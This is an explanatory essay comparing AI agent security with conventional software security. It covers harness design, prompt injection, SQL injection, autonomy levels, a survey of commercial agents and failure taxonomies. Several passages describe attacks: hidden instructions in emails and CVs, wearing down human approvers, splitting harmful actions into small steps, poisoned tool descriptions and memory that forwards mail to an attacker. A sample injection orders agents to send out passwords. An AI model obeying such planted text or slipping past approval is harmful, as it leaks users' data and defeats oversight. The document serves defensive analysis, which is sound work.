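# Why safeguards for AI agents are hard to generalise, compared with conventional software security

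## What is an AI agent, and how does conventional security protect software?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A chatbot answers questions with text, while an agent built on the same model can also open files, run commands, send email or cancel a booking, then check the result and choose the next step. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, works across its user's email, calendar, local files and web accounts. Companies have also begun to use agents in customer support and healthcare.

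Agents run on ordinary computers, and computer security is an old discipline with some very general tools. An operating system can stop one program from reading another's memory without any knowledge of what either program is for. Researchers disagree about how much of that generality survives when a language model chooses the actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and four other institutions, treats the matter as a case of systems security: distrust the model, as an operating system distrusts any program, and enforce the rules outside it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes as a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and is gloomier. He thinks language models are "inherently confusable", and that anyone who deploys one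 will have to live with some leftover risk. (The two positions are closer than they sound, since both put their main trust in rules outside the model.)

The word "agent" was vague until recently. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and security researchers have adopted this definition. Usage still varies, however. A few weeks later, Willison noted that OpenAI's press material defined an agent as a system that works independently on the user's behalf, which is broad enough that it could include a good spam filter.

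### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a single request through an OpenClaw-type agent. The user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

The first part to act is the harness, the software around the model. It waits for an event, which may be a message, a timer or a signal from another service. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to this agent at all. The harness then collects what the model will need: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools on hand (here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer), the earlier conversation, and anything in memory that bears on the request, such as the user's city. It joins all this into one long text, the system prompt, and puts the user's message after it. Those two items open a message list. From there the loop is short enough to write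 out, slightly simplified:

```
messages = [system prompt, user's message]
repeat, up to a fixed number of times:
    output = model(messages)
    append output to messages
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run the tool
        append result to messages
    if the task is finished: stop
send the reply to the user
```

On the first pass, the model might produce a request to call the weather service for a certain city and dates. This request is only structured text. The harness parses it, runs the tool with the arguments it contains, and appends the forecast to the list. On the second pass, the model receives the whole list, including the forecast, and produces a request to write a file. The harness writes the file and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model produces a closing message, which the harness sends back through the gateway.

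An agent has at least five parts that matter for security. The model chooses each step. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and keeps the records. (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tools that the model works from, but some papers use "scaffold" for the harness itself.) Tools are programs with defined arguments. The essay *What is an agent?* divides them into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because a tool that fetches a web page also sends out the page's address, which can contain data.

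Memory is whatever the harness stores between sessions and feeds back in later. Permissions determine what the tools can reach. An OpenClaw user typically provides account credentials, access keys for outside services and access to much of the local disk, because the agent is of little use without them.

A configuration is one particular combination of these parts, together with any human oversight. A deployment is a configuration used in a real setting, with real data and people it can affect. Deployed agents differ in all of these parts. United Nations University therefore concludes that evaluating the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent, because a harness with narrow permissions and good recovery can make a modest model dependable, and a poor harness can make a strong one unreliable.

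A rule for an agent can go in the model's instructions or in the harness code. The OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep standing instructions in text files, which usually include some security advice to the model. The advice takes effect only through the model, so text that arrives later can override it. This is a probabilistic control because it relies on a trained model's judgement and fails some fraction of the time. Harness code that refuses to delete files outside one folder is a deterministic control, which gives the same result for the same request every time. Nearly all conventional security controls are deterministic.

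### Security, safety and prompt injection

Security deals with harm that an adversary causes. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder sort violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use. Modern textbooks list the same three concerns as confidentiality, integrity and availability.

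Safety is harder to define. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers and practitioners use both words loosely. The paper distinguishes them by the source of risk: security requirements hold against an adversary, and safety requirements hold against accidents and faults. It also shows that the wording of a rule does little to indicate which kind it is. For example, a company might require approval for any refund above $50. A fraudster can try to get round that rule and an agent can break it by mistake, so it is a security requirement or a safety requirement depending on which risk one is considering.

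In a wider usage, safety covers harm from any cause, and security is the part of safety that involves an adversary. This usage is more convenient for agents because the damage often looks the same with or without an adversary. Hong and colleagues mention a benchmark in which an airline agent can cancel a flight that has already flown. This can happen without an attacker because the rule against it is only in the model's instructions, not in the harness. A check in the harness would stop the cancellation whether a customer had tricked the model or the model had made a mistake. For the same reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for controls that apply regardless of cause.

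Prompt injection, the attack that most concerns agent builders, uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest invoice to a certain address. The harness works as it should and appends the email to the message list. The list now holds both the user's request and the stranger's instruction as text, and nothing in it forces the model to treat the stranger's instruction only as content to summarise. If the model then calls the email tool with the invoice attached, the harness runs that call with the user's permissions.

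Security people call this version indirect because the attacker never had access to the agent and only wrote something that it would read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve him for interview. He explains that a language model does not distinguish between instructions and data; it predicts the next token (roughly, a fragment of a word) from all the text so far.

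He prefers to treat the problem as a case of an older one, the "confused deputy", in which someone with low privileges induces a component with high privileges to misuse them. This suggests a rule of thumb, which he takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent should not have that right while it reads a stranger's mail. The rule would stop the theft of the invoice, but it would also stop the agent from answering the stranger's reasonable question about a meeting.

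### The conventional architecture

Conventional security treats a program as untrusted: the system around it should stay secure even if the program is badly written or malicious. For example, a photo-editing app on an Android phone might try to read a file belonging to the banking app. The photo app cannot access the storage directly, so it has to send a request across a boundary to the operating system. There, a component called the reference monitor checks the request against the security policy, an explicit statement of which actions and information flows are permitted. The policy does not allow one app to read another's private files, so the monitor denies the request, and the photo app's code cannot override that decision.

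The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for this to hold. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce its policy. In the Android case, that means the operating system, the monitor, the stored policy and the underlying hardware. The photo app is kept outside it so that even a million buggy apps can't weaken the boundary, provided that the much smaller trusted part is sound.

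Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple hardware version. A register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. The base is the lowest memory address that the running program may use, and the bound is how far beyond it the program may go. Extra hardware on the path to memory compares every address with the register. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the hardware allows a reference to address 45,000 and blocks a reference to 52,000.

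If any program could load any values into the register, there would be no protection. So the processor keeps one further bit, which is on only while the supervisor (the core of the operating system) is running, and the register accepts new values only when that bit is on. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point. The scheme does not depend on what the programs do, so it works for both a payroll system and a chess program, and for programs written after the hardware was made.

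The idea of the reference monitor is slightly older than that tutorial. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He represented the policy as a matrix with users and programs down the side and files and devices across the top. Each cell lists the kinds of access that the user or program may have to that file or device. The mechanism that enforces the policy must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it meets the first two requirements.

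Anderson then applied this standard to a real system. The HIS 635 computer had a bounds register much like the one above, but its operating system, GCOS III, switched the check off while doing input and output for a user, so the system failed the second requirement. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have meant failing the third, because GCOS III had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anybody to analyse completely. It would also have meant failing the first, because testers had already broken into GCOS III several times.

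Three principles from this tradition come up constantly in work on agents.

Under the principle of **least privilege**, every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the current task. This limits the damage a mistake or break-in can do, though it doesn't prevent mistakes.

**Complete mediation** requires the system to check every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If the system stores an earlier decision to save time, it must update that decision whenever someone's authority changes.

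**Information-flow control** labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go, even after a program has legitimately received it. ADEPT, an early time-sharing system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, tracked the classification of all the data that went into a file and labelled the file with the highest level found.

The third principle covers a gap in the other two. An app may be allowed to read the user's location and to use the network, so a yes-or-no check on each request would pass both. The system can stop the app from sending the location to an advertiser only if a label travels with the data. All three principles are harder to apply to agents, partly because the user sets a new task in plain language each time and partly because a model mixes all its inputs together.

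### A fix that works everywhere: SQL injection

The clearest example of a reusable safeguard comes from databases. Most database applications send their commands in a language called SQL, and many used to build those commands by gluing text together. A bank's website might take the name that a visitor has typed and place it between quotation marks:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '[typed text]'
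```

With the name `tom`, this fetches Tom's balance. An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead, and the database receives:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true of every row, and the database returns everybody's balance. The database has correctly carried out a valid command, but the attacker wrote part of it. This resembles the email with the invoice, and David C wrote his article because he kept meeting security professionals who treated the two attacks as more alike than they are.

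One response is to hunt for dangerous characters in the input and neutralise them, which programmers call escaping. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes free guidance on web security, strongly discourages relying on it. The details vary from one database to another, and the foundation will not guarantee that escaping stops every attack. It recommends prepared statements instead. The application first defines the command with a question mark where the name will go:

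```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

That fixes the structure of the command to one column, one table and one comparison. The application then supplies the name separately, as a value. If the attacker types the same string as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, finds none, and returns nothing.

Practically every programming language that can query databases supports parameterised queries, in which a question mark holds the place of a value the user supplies. No value can change the structure of the command. This holds for all possible inputs, so the developer does not have to predict new attacks. A reviewer can check for the protection by reading the code, without launching any attacks. The same mechanism works for a bank and a bookshop because it depends on the database engine, whose grammar defines where the command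 ends and the value begins, and not on anything specific to either business. A language model's input has no such boundary, so a prompt has no equivalent of the question mark.

Prepared statements also have limits. They cannot accept table names, column names or sort directions as values, so OWASP advises developers to choose these from a fixed list in their own code. More importantly, they do not check whether a user is entitled to the data requested. If a customer enters another customer's name, a correctly written prepared statement will return the other customer's balance unless another check prevents it. Developers therefore also need to apply least privilege. For example, a web page that only reads balances should connect to the database through an account that can only read that table.

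### How conventional systems still fail

None of this has made conventional software safe. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. He now rarely finds the flaw in websites, but OWASP's guidance still describes it as very common. Invicti, which sells web-security scanners and so has a reason to stress the danger, points to a 2025 flaw of this type in the database PostgreSQL that played a part in a breach affecting the US Treasury. These accounts can all be true, because a flaw can become rare across millions of sites and still appear in one product that thousands of organisations use.

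Attackers sometimes get around a protection without breaking it. Modern processors let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so an attacker who writes instructions into memory cannot run them. This enforces the same separation of data from commands in hardware. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code that were already in memory and already executable, which let them run their own program without violating the rule.

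People are another weak point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes three kinds of mistake: a user approves a permission request without understanding it, an administrator writes a policy that is too permissive, or a developer leaves a bug in the monitor that lets some requests bypass the check. Permissive policies are tempting because they save trouble. OWASP urges developers not to give their applications administrator rights over the database, but acknowledges that everything just works when they do. A monitor that enforces such a policy perfectly will still allow requests it should block, and nothing in the architecture will reveal the mistake.

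These failures reflect a logical difficulty that the founders of the field recognised. A secure system has a negative aim, to prevent *all* unauthorized use, so proving that it succeeds would require showing that its designers had anticipated every threat. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises against a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and they offered their design principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Anderson argued that a system's security would remain unknown even if a testing team failed to break in, though no team he knew of had failed. His remedy was the small monitor that people can analyse in full. He acknowledged that even this assumes that the system knows who its users are, that nobody can steal the disks, and that the communication lines are secure.

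Agents inherit all these weaknesses, because the harness, the tools and the machine underneath are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Pirch and colleagues report that by the spring of 2026, about half a year after its release, OpenClaw had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including 5 of critical and 41 of high severity.

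## How much do deployed agents differ from one another?

A bounds register works the same way whatever program is running, but many safeguards for agents depend on what the agent does. For example, a rule that stops an email agent from writing to strangers is no use for a coding agent that never sends email. So how hard it is to generalise safeguards depends partly on how much agents vary, and in what respects.

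### Four dimensions and five user roles

Researchers have not agreed on which properties of agents to compare. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, derive four properties from seven definitions of an agent in computer science: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five, including learning and consistency over time, which are not on the first list.

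Each of the four properties has a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its scale is adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At level 1 the system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 nobody oversees it. Goal complexity runs from one goal that the agent can pursue directly to goals that it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. The top level is for agents that generate their own goals. Generality runs from mastering one game to doing every cognitive task that people do.

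Efficacy, the power to change the environment, depends on how much the agent can alter and how much the setting matters. The setting may be a simulation, a "mediated" setting in which people have to carry out whatever the system suggests, or the physical world. An agent with slight powers over physical objects gets a 3, and so does an agent with middling powers in a mediated setting. This scheme fits office work badly. For example, an agent that deletes a customer database is not in a simulation, needs no human to carry out the deletion, and touches nothing physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as heuristics.

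Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic with tools attached, both got a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo can only affect the outcome of a game, so it got a 1 for efficacy, while Claude got a 3. A Waymo self-driving car scored higher than both on autonomy and efficacy, but lower than Claude on generality. A single ranking from weak agents to strong ones would hide these differences. More importantly for security, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one base model can score very differently depending on its tools and setting, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

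Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, approach autonomy from the user's side. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed (the request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the user's role:

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the work and finds the sources. The agent suggests search terms and summarises on request.
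- **Collaborator (L2).** The two share a plan and divide the work. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences. The user can comment or pause the work, but may have no way to take control.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or when an action needs permission, such as logging in to a website.
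- **Observer (L5).** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

On this view, the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, which is separate from its capabilities. A strong agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a simple one that does sums in the background all day.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is a sensible default, but the levels describe an agent's design, not how people use it. An approver who clicks yes to everything is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an L4 agent carries similar risks to an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the L5 agent does alone.

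*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, following the work as it happens or reviewing the result, and that their effort varies with risk, trust and time pressure. It adds that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. Two deployments with identical settings can therefore get very different amounts of oversight. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because research on oversight in real workplaces is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

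### Thirty commercial agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared 30 products as they stood on December 31, 2025. They started from 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models and checked against existing lists.

The 30 agents included probably differ from one another less than agents in general do, because the selection criteria exclude specialised agents, such as those for legal work, and agents that companies run only internally. To be included, an agent had to work with a fair degree of autonomy, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a high-level goal, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be significant, which meant having heavy search traffic, a popular code repository, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of major AI companies.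 Members of the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without engineering skills.

Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, or agents that operate a phone or desktop. The other 13 are platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, that businesses use to build agents for their own workflows.

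Even in this filtered group, users have very different amounts of control. Chat assistants are mostly at L1 to L3. The standard Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT products carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. But one product can cover most of the scale, since ordinary chat is L1 and a "deep research" mode in the same application runs at L3 to L5. Browser agents are at L4 to L5. After a user sends a request to Comet or to Browser Use's agent, the user can't easily steer it until it finishes.

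Enterprise platforms are different again because the person who designs the agent is often absent when it runs. An employee sets the agent's triggers, permitted actions and limits on a visual canvas. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this at L1 to L2, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. On six platforms, including Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, an incoming email or a changed database record can start the agent with no human involved in the task.

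Approval rules also vary. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents alongside 21 papers and open-source systems. It found that most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they granted earlier, but few of the research systems do.

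Records of what an agent did range from full to nearly absent. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions with the model's visible reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Twelve agents either give users no usage statistics or only notify them when they reach a limit.

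Agents also differ in how easily a person can stop them. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that act autonomously do not (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A policy that "a person must be able to intervene" can therefore mean pressing a key in Claude Code, but shutting down all of a company's agents elsewhere.

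Safety is harder to compare because so much information is missing. The index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, covering things like sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off environment), internal test results, outside testing and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields. The share of empty fields was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Developers may have run tests that the index doesn't include, because the researchers relied on public documents, did no experiments of their own, and received substantive comments from developers in only 4 of 30 cases.

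Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count may be too high, because the index's entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, which is one of the models it can run on. An outsider comparing two of the other 26 agents has at best the test results for the underlying models, which may well be the same.

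### A shared base

Deployed agents may be much the same, because nearly all of the 30 agents in the index use models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. The main exceptions come from Chinese developers, who run their own models. Connections to tools are also becoming standard, with twenty of the agents supporting the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data sources.

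The best reason to doubt that agents differ too much for general safeguards is that many of them depend on the same few models. If a model tends to obey instructions hidden in web pages, every agent that uses it starts with this weakness. Staufer and colleagues warn that a drop in one model's safety could affect many products at once, much as a service outage would. The shared dependence also helps defenders. A provider that makes its model more resistant improves every product that adopts the new version, and evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models instead of a separate one for each company.

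Even when agents share a model, a fix to that model is not enough to protect them all. A provider can make its model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, but it can't offer a guarantee like the one a database engine gives with prepared statements. Attacks that still get past the model then act through harnesses and permissions that differ from product to product.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that an injection that does little harm inside a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes in one with broad file access and stored credentials. The model's provider may have no control over those settings. On HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, the platform automatically selects an OpenAI model, the business customer chooses what the agent may do, and neither can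 fully see the other's contribution.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company uses one model in three places. This is a made-up example, but its details follow real products.

| | Email assistant | Coding agent | Enterprise workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrusted inputs** | Messages and attachments from outside | Third-party code, web pages, bug reports from strangers | Customer emails, web forms, database fields that customers filled in |
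| **Actions that are hard or impossible to undo** | Sending a message | Publishing a secret, deleting files that have no backup, running commands on a live system | Paying a refund, writing to a customer, changing a record that other systems then copy |
| **Who can intervene** | The user, if the assistant shows drafts before sending | The programmer at the keyboard, unless automatic approval is on | An administrator, often only afterwards |

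Now suppose the same hostile text reaches all three: an instruction to send any passwords the agent can find to an outside address. The email assistant has an inbox that may contain passwords and a tool for sending mail, so it depends on the user to notice something odd in the draft. The coding agent may find access keys in a configuration file, but if its sandbox blocks network access, it can't send them anywhere. (Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind.)

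Which of the three deployments is most exposed depends on the attack. The workflow agent might run at night with nobody watching, but if it can only read and write customer records, it should have no passwords to find and no channel for sending them. Breeze has some similar protection, because its actions mostly stay within the company's own databases and tools. If the hostile text were meant to obtain a false refund instead, a workflow agent that can pay refunds would be the most exposed of the three.

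The company also cannot copy its best safeguard from one agent to the others. Cutting off the network would make the email assistant useless, and asking a person to approve each step would defeat the purpose of a workflow that runs overnight. All three agents do need a limit on where data can go after they have read something untrusted. Someone who sees agent security as ordinary systems security could fairly call this one principle with three implementations, but the company would still have to write and check all three.

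Evidence on real use suggests that most agent actions are easier to reverse than this example implies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface through which other developers use its models. According to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, a vendor's summary of the study, 73% of actions on that interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. Nearly half of all tool use was software engineering, where version control keeps earlier copies of the work. The irreversible share would be much higher for an assistant that answers mail all day.

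### Counting configurations

The parts of an agent multiply. As an illustration, take 5 models, 4 harnesses, 6 sets of tools, 3 permission levels and 3 modes of oversight. If every combination is possible, the number of configurations is

5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,080.

These inputs are arbitrary and probably too low. If users can switch ten tools on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tools instead of six, which raises the total to 184,320. Developers also keep updating the parts.

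The total of 1,080 configurations is, however, weak evidence by itself that safeguards are hard to generalise. Ordinary computers also come in a vast number of configurations, and memory protection works on them without anyone testing each one. The difficulty depends on how many configurations behave differently with respect to a given harm, and that could be far fewer than 1,080.

In the easiest case, each part affects the risk separately, so swapping one model for another makes the same difference whatever the harness and tools. A tester could then measure one baseline configuration and change one part of it at a time. That takes 1 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 17 tests, from which the tester can calculate the other 1,063 results.

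This approach fails if the parts interact, as they do in the theft of an invoice by email. A tool for reading strangers' messages is fairly harmless if the agent can't send anything, as is a tool for sending mail if the agent reads only trusted files. All seventeen tests could therefore pass and still miss a dangerous combination. Testing every pair of options from two different parts takes at least 30 configurations, because 5 models and 6 tool sets already make 30 pairs. Even that could miss a harm that arises only when a certain model, tool set and permission level occur together, so in the worst case a tester would need to try all 1,080 configurations.

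Feng and colleagues proposed that independent bodies certify an agent's maximum autonomy level. Each certificate would cover one technical specification in one environment. Adding a tool that can manipulate a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, though minor changes could go through a quicker procedure. Whether real agents need this much caution depends on how strongly their parts interact, which can only be determined by measurement.

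Deterministic controls can reduce the number of configurations to check without any testing of models. If all four harnesses refuse to send data to an unapproved address, whatever the model requests, the choice of model no longer matters for that harm, which leaves 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 216 configurations. If the refusal also holds for every tool set, permission level and oversight mode, a reviewer only has to read the code of the four harnesses to check the rule. The rule does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, so all 1,080 configurations still have to be checked for that harm.

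## In how many ways can an agent fail?

How hard an agent is to secure depends on how many ways it can fail, as well as how many configurations there are. Published lists of failures differ widely because the people who compiled them were looking for different things.

People choosing safeguards will find it most useful to sort agent failures by cause. An outsider may attack the agent, or a tool or stored memory may already contain something harmful. The agent may misread an instruction or build on an early mistake. It may pursue its task in ways nobody authorised, or several agents may together cause harm that none would cause alone. One incident can have several of these causes, and the best-documented incident of 2026 had at least two.

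### Two lists with different aims

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the team's taxonomy of agent failures. The team started with failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, asked colleagues across the company to vet them, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society. For example, it is a safety failure if an agent gives some users worse service than others without being instructed to. The taxonomy also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more once a model can act. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, is an existing failure.

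That first version was largely a forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of tests against deployed agents and adds seven categories. Two concern the tools that an agent installs: compromise of their supply chain and abuse of the protocols that connect them. Two concern gradual manipulation, either by instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal, or by data that an attacker plants early in a long session to skew later steps. The other three are hostile content in images or on screens, a compromised agent that claims false authority over another, and disclosure of an agent's internal design, which shows an attacker what to target.

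All seven describe an attack or make one easier, as one would expect from a red team. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures that need no attacker. It draws on records of multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The seven open-source systems it studied failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time.

Six experts read about 150 of these records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They had no list of failures in advance. They named what they found, compared it with earlier finds, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new, which took each of them more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled the same records separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. After three rounds they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement with luck taken out:

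κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The result was 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the finished task. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 records. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people agreed with 83% of the ones it marked, so the study's percentages are approximate. Design failures make up about 44% of the total. The most common are repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%) and disobeying the task's specification (11.8%). The design share was similar, at 42%, in an earlier version of the study with just over 200 records, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*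 (2026) summarises.

Cemri and colleagues also tried their definitions on two systems and two sets of tasks that they had not used to write them. Agreement between annotators was still 0.79, so the definitions work well on new systems and tasks. However, not all of the failures occur in every kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different parties and keep their own private records. Three of the 14 modes do not arise there because they depend on a shared process. One of these is repeating steps, which was the most common design failure. New failures also arise, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

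### Attack from outside

Prompt injection is the main route for an outside attacker. Microsoft's red team found it the most reliable way into the agents it tested. In several engagements, the testers used one piece of outside content to steal data or reach further systems, without any human action after the agent started. Microsoft names no products and gives no rates, but the tests were run on deployed systems.

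The testers defeated human approval more often than any other safeguard. Sometimes they wore users down with requests until approval became a habit, or split a harmful action into steps so small that none seemed to need review. They also exploited agents in which the model decides when to request approval, which makes the approval step a probabilistic control even though a human gives the answer.

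Microsoft recommends that ordinary code, rather than the model, determine when the agent must ask for approval. The code should also break a compound action into its parts before anyone approves it. The text on the approval screen should come from the actual tool calls, since an agent under an attacker's influence may describe them misleadingly. Less reversible actions should need stronger approval, but all these measures help only if the person reads the screen.

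### Compromised tools and poisoned memory

Tool descriptions are part of the model's input, so whoever writes a tool can include instructions to the model in its description. A malicious description can change an agent's behaviour even if the tool's code is harmless. It can also change how the agent uses its other tools, because the model receives all the descriptions together.

Microsoft reports that investigators have found 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. This kind of malware is familiar, and so is most of the recommended defence. A company should keep an inventory of every component its agents use, verify who published each one, and fix the version so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The new recommendation is to treat a tool's description as code and scan it for hidden instructions. A valid signature proves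 who wrote a description and that nobody has altered it since, but the description may still be harmful.

An attack can last longer when an agent has memory. In the theft of an invoice by email, the hostile instruction stops mattering once the message is out of the model's input. But if the assistant first saves the instruction to memory, the harness will supply it again next week, when the original email may be gone. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* includes a case study in which testers poisoned an email assistant's memory so that it forwarded internal messages to an attacker. The attack worked about 40% of the time at first, and more than 80% of the time after a change to the assistant's prompt.

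Microsoft advises developers to require outside validation for every memory update, limit which components can use the memory, and control the format of what goes in. The format rule can be very effective. An assistant that can store only a time zone, a language and a preferred meeting length, each from a fixed list, has nowhere to store an instruction. Prepared statements protect databases in a similar way. But the assistant also can't remember anything its developer did not foresee, and remembering such things is much of the reason for giving it a memory.

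### Misread instructions and errors that grow

In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. In some runs, the chief product officer agent disobeyed its instructions by ending a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, which raised the overall success rate by 9.4% without using a better model. They conclude that many failures come from the design of the system, so developers can often fix them by changing that design.

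Mistakes matter more in a loop because each step starts from the results of the previous ones. Suppose every step goes right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and the agent can't recover from one. A task of 50 steps then succeeds with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the probability of success over 50 steps rises from 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 to 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90. Real errors are seldom independent and agents sometimes recover from them, so these figures only illustrate how much a good check can help.

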